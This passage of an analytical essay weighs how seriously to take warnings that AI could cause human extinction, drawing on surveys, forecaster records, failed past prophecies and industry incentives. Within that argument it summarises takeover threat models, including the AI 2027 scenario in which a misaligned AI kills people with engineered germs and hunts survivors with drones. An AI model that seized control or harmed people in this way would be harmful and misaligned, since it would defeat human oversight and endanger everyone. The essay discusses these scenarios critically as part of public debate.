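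Neither of the older surveys is a reliable sample of the field. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers. He declined because he thought the questions took the danger for granted, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If other sceptics did the same, the results exaggerate researchers' concern. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and analysed answers from about 4% of them, so the views of the rest are unknown.

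Goldman warned that agreement among experts counts for little if they are all repeating one another. Many of the people who warn about extinction work for the same few companies and read the same forums, so a hundred of them provide much less evidence than a hundred independent opinions. Surveys of researchers in many countries and specialities are better evidence than a list of famous names. Someone with no opinion of their own could reasonably choose an estimate between the superforecasters' 0.4% and the researchers' 5%. That is lower than Hubinger's figure and covers much more than a decade, but it does not justify ignoring the danger.

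### Who has been right about AI so far

The superforecasters' low estimate deserves weight because they have good records, but their record on AI is poor. The same tournament asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The median superforecaster expected this in 2035 and the median AI specialist in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, about ten years earlier than the superforecasters expected and five years earlier than the specialists did.

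Superforecasters have since changed their views. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The public may therefore be calm partly because they believe powerful AI is a long way off.

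Some forecasters who worry about AI catastrophe have predicted AI progress well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a group of forecasters, three-quarters of whom saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. The group's median forecasts for tests of AI research skills in 2025 were mostly accurate. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that forecasters had underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

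Someone who predicted AI test scores correctly could still be wrong about extinction. The chance that AI kills everyone this century is the chance that people build superintelligence multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. A forecaster who put these at 10% and 4% would get 0.4%. If fast progress persuades the forecaster to raise the first figure to 60%, the estimate rises to 2.4%. Underestimating progress made the original estimate six times too low, but nobody has a track record of predicting whether superintelligence would kill everyone.

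### What failed prophecies show

John Mueller thinks people worried far too much about nuclear war and are doing the same with AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) lists prominent people who wrongly predicted the end of civilisation. After the First World War, a British prime minister expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation. In 1979, the political scientist Hans Morgenthau declared that "the world is moving ineluctably towards a third world war" and that nothing could prevent it. Mueller thinks alarmists then turned to Japan, China and terrorism, and later to AI.

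*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay by James Lewis of the Washington think tank CSIS, lists similar past warnings. In 1964 the New Republic announced an age of famine, and in the 1970s writers called a world population of four billion unsustainable. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) adds warnings about pollution and the exhaustion of natural resources.

Some of these predictions were less wrong than the lists suggest. The war that was predicted to end European civilisation killed about 50 million people. A 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions was not far off either. James Lewis counts it as a failure because Covid-19 killed seven million people in three years, but that is roughly the number of deaths that governments officially attributed to the virus. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million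 deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone.

The lists also leave out warnings that people should have heeded. Price and Connelly, who have both held senior posts at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, mention a ship's captain who would not slow down for icebergs. They also mention the NASA committee that ignored engineers' warnings about the space shuttle's O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed Challenger in 1986. No list could include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to write the list.

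Still, Mueller's examples show that intelligent people can easily talk themselves into expecting the end of the world. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much these failed warnings should count against a new one. Someone who starts with no idea how often such warnings come true, and sees n of them fail in a row, should give the next one a probability of 1 / (n + 2). After 20 failures that is about 4.5%, and it takes 98 failures to reach 1%. A sceptic could reasonably start lower, since extinction is a more extreme claim than famine or war. But past failures alone would not justify treating the AI warning as negligible.

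Goldman's test also concerns an expert's own record, so Morgenthau's mistakes don't count against Hinton. And some of the people who know most about AI are warning about it, whereas the physicists who knew most about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, assured the public that it would not create a black hole and swallow the Earth.

Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, argues that fear of the apocalypse has always been mainly a concern of elites. In 1014, after years of Viking attacks, the Archbishop of York preached that the world was nearing its end, while ordinary people in England had more immediate troubles. Robbins compares this sermon to a letter in which British lords, members of Parliament and a bishop warned that AI could kill everyone within a decade. When the pollster Ipsos asked Britons to name the country's main problems without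 suggesting answers, AI did not feature.

The archbishop was wrong that the world was about to end, but he had good reason to fear for England. King Æthelred had already fled to Normandy, and within two years a Danish king ruled the country. Ordinary people had little interest in the apocalypse, but they still suffered from the Viking attacks.

Robbins also doubts that the letter's signatories mean what they say. In 2023 the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to bomb an illegal data centre even at some risk of nuclear war. Robbins thinks anyone who truly feared extinction would agree. That might be true of someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, but a person who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can sincerely want a law against superintelligence and still think air strikes are too dangerous.

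### Whether the AI warnings have cried wolf

The villagers in the fable could check at once whether there was a wolf, but most AI warnings have been about future systems, and it is too early to know whether they were false alarms. Hinton said in 2023 that AI might surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, which means 2028 at the earliest. The March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" but gave no date for them.

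The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* is easier to check. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) noted with some amusement that 2027 was about six weeks away. The forecasters had considered that year the most likely when they published the scenario in April 2025, though their median dates were later. But in the ending Pinker quotes, AI kills humanity with biological weapons in mid-2030, so that prediction will not have failed if everyone is alive at the end of 2027. In November 2026, the project repeated its forecast that AI would be able to do the work of the AI companies' own researchers by the end of 2027. If AI still can't do that work by then, the project will have been wrong about something important.

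Mueller complains that people who warn of a 10% chance can't lose, since if humanity survives they can say they were "90 percent right". A decade without catastrophe would hardly count against such a warning, just as it would hardly count against a forecast of nuclear war. Forecasts that give a larger chance over a shorter period are easier to test. Wennerberg quotes one from the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who saw perhaps a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally.

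Suppose a listener thinks Shlegeris is as likely to be right as someone who puts the risk near zero. After one quiet year, the listener should still give Shlegeris's view a 44% chance (0.8 / 1.8). If Shlegeris repeats the forecast every year and nothing happens, that chance falls to 25% after five years and 10% after ten. People would then be right to stop listening, but in December 2026 they don't have such a record.

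### Who gains from the warnings

The interests of AI companies are a better reason for suspicion than Mueller's list. Ball argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied only, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball wishes journalists had asked where such claims come from.

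Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising. Investors want to own the most powerful technology in history, and a technology that could end civilisation must be powerful. But the themes he found in more than 70 AI commercials included efficiency and empowerment, which suggests that companies don't expect fear to attract ordinary customers, though investors may react differently.

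Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that people at AI companies believe their own warnings, but argues that a decade of these warnings has made the companies richer because investors respond to each one with more money. It is hard to tell how much of that money the warnings attracted, since AI's rapid improvement also gave investors good reason to invest.

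Some of the people giving warnings had little to gain. Coxon left Anthropic ten weeks before it sold shares to the public, and wrote in posts reprinted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that "This is not a marketing stunt." He added that executives choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. If so, the companies have understated the danger in public rather than exaggerating it to raise money.

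Academics have given similar warnings. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, said in 2023 that he saw a 20% chance of catastrophe. He and Hinton also co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with other academics and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Academics can have interests too, such as research grants and fame, and Marcus estimates that campaigners against AI catastrophe have raised close to a billion dollars. But professors do not need to convince investors that AI is powerful.

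In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to help develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Their motives are mixed, because a slowdown could make their shares less valuable, but one that bound every company might also protect the leading companies from new competitors.

A company's interests affect how much we can learn from its warning, but not whether the warning is true. If a company would announce that its product might kill everyone whether or not it believed this, the announcement is no evidence of danger, and listeners should keep the opinion they already had. Some people go further and treat the marketing motive as a sign that the danger is fake. That would make sense only if companies were more likely to give warnings when AI was safe.

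### Whether they are experts on the right subject

The people giving the warnings have the stronger credentials, at least on the technology. Hinton has a Nobel prize and Bengio is the most cited living scientist. But Marcus usefully distinguishes what AI researchers know about their companies from what they know about the world. Coxon is a good witness to what his colleagues believe. Whether superintelligence could wipe out humanity also depends on biology, warfare and how governments respond, and people don't learn much about those by training AI models.

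People who do know about warfare and governments are worried too. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners and policymakers. According to the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% thought the probability of an AI catastrophe had reached or passed the most they would accept to keep pursuing American leadership in AI. They answered before the summer's breaches at OpenAI. But a catastrophe can be much smaller than extinction, so their answers support concern about AI more than Hubinger's particular fear.

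Goldman's remaining test is the quality of the arguments. Laypeople may not follow them fully, but they can see whether each side answers the other's objections. Marcus says he has never seen anyone explain well why a superintelligent machine that wanted power would go on to kill every human being. This is a fair challenge, because taking control of a country is much easier than finding everyone in it. *AI 2027* offers an explanation in which the AI infects most people with quiet-spreading germs, then sends drones after survivors in bunkers and submarines. But added detail can make a story more persuasive while making it less likely to come true, since every extra step also has to happen.

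Marcus accepts that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually, though not soon, so he disagrees with Hubinger mainly about when it will happen and what the machines could do. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports wide agreement that today's chatbots are not plotting to end the world, and cites an international safety report finding that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Hubinger had said much the same about present models, so these reassurances don't count against the warning.

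Comparing the two sides' arguments does not produce a clear winner. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker refused, arguing that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth. Goldman would partly agree, because a quick and confident speaker can look like the better expert without being one.

### What the numbers measure

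Many of the best-known estimates are for different outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can mean extinction, a lesser catastrophe or permanent loss of power. The figures below for Bengio and Amodei come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and Alexander's comes from Pinker's article.

| Who | Outcome | Probability |
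|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, published 2023 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI specialists in the same tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, no date | 5% (median) |
| Dario Amodei | Something goes "catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilisation | 10–25% |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | 20% |
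| Scott Alexander | AI causes extinction, no date | 20–33% |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | More than 10% |

Hubinger's estimate is more extreme than it looks beside the others, because it covers the worst outcome over the shortest period. Paul Christiano gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. That wording avoids false precision, but it also makes it harder to say later that he was wrong.

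The answers also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a March 2026 survey of people before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The median answer beforehand was about 50%, ten times the figure researchers gave for a very similar question, and the abstract gives 70% afterwards. People who attend such events are already unusually worried, and the question specified that nobody would impede AI development. Even so, the median rose 20 points in one evening, so these probabilities are not measurements.

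The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that forecasters have only personal judgement to rely on. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past human extinctions to count. There is also no theory that predicts what superintelligence would do, as the laws of physics predict an asteroid's path. Nobody can check how accurate a person's judgement is about such rare events.

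Forecasting contests can't reliably show who is better at estimating very small probabilities. A common scoring method squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that doesn't. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% gets a penalty of 0.0001, and a forecast of 0.01% gets a penalty of almost zero. The first forecast was a hundred times higher, but the difference in score is too small to notice. A superforecaster's strong record on elections therefore gives little reason to prefer their 0.38% estimate for extinction to someone else's 3%.

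This is the strongest reason to doubt Hubinger's figure, and it applies equally to confident reassurance. If nobody can tell whether the risk is 10% or 1%, nobody can tell that it is one in a million. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* argues that such distant uncertainties make planning impractical and that people should concentrate on real, present harms. But a government that makes no plans is still relying on a guess that the danger is small or far away.

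### How much concern is left

A listener can discount an estimate without rejecting it. Suppose someone is 90% sure that Hubinger's judgement is worthless and the true risk is practically zero, but allows a 10% chance that the 10% estimate is right. They should then act on a risk of 10% of 10%, or 1%. To get down to 0.1%, they would have to be 99% sure that Hubinger, Hinton and the others who find such an estimate reasonable are wrong. That is a lot of confidence, given how often people have underestimated AI progress.

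Cutting the estimate tenfold still leaves about 80 million expected deaths over the decade, or eight million a year. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year.

| Chance of extinction within ten years | Expected deaths per year | Compared with road deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 million | About 67 times as many |
| 1% | 8 million | About 7 times as many |
| 0.1% | 800,000 | About two-thirds as many |
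| One in a million | 800 | Fewer than die on the roads in a day |

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that multiplying a made-up probability by eight billion gives a made-up number of deaths. They would be right, and nobody should treat 80 million as a forecast. The table is more useful for showing how low the probability must be before the danger stops mattering. Someone who wants to ignore the danger has to defend a probability far below 0.1%, and none of the grounds for doubt supports a probability that low.

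People can therefore reasonably think that Hubinger's figure is several times too high, give no weight to warnings that companies use to raise money, and worry more from day to day about misinformation or jobs. But Morgenthau's mistake about nuclear war is not a good reason to call the danger a hoax, and neither is the fact that Anthropic was about to sell shares.

If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1%, or even 0.1%, AI deserves at least as much attention from governments as road safety gets, including binding rules, independent inspectors and public money for research, provided these would reduce the risk. Road safety doesn't require drivers to be frightened, and most people who support crash tests seldom think about them. A person could likewise take the AI warnings seriously by supporting such precautions, and voting for them when candidates offer them, while otherwise living much as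 before.
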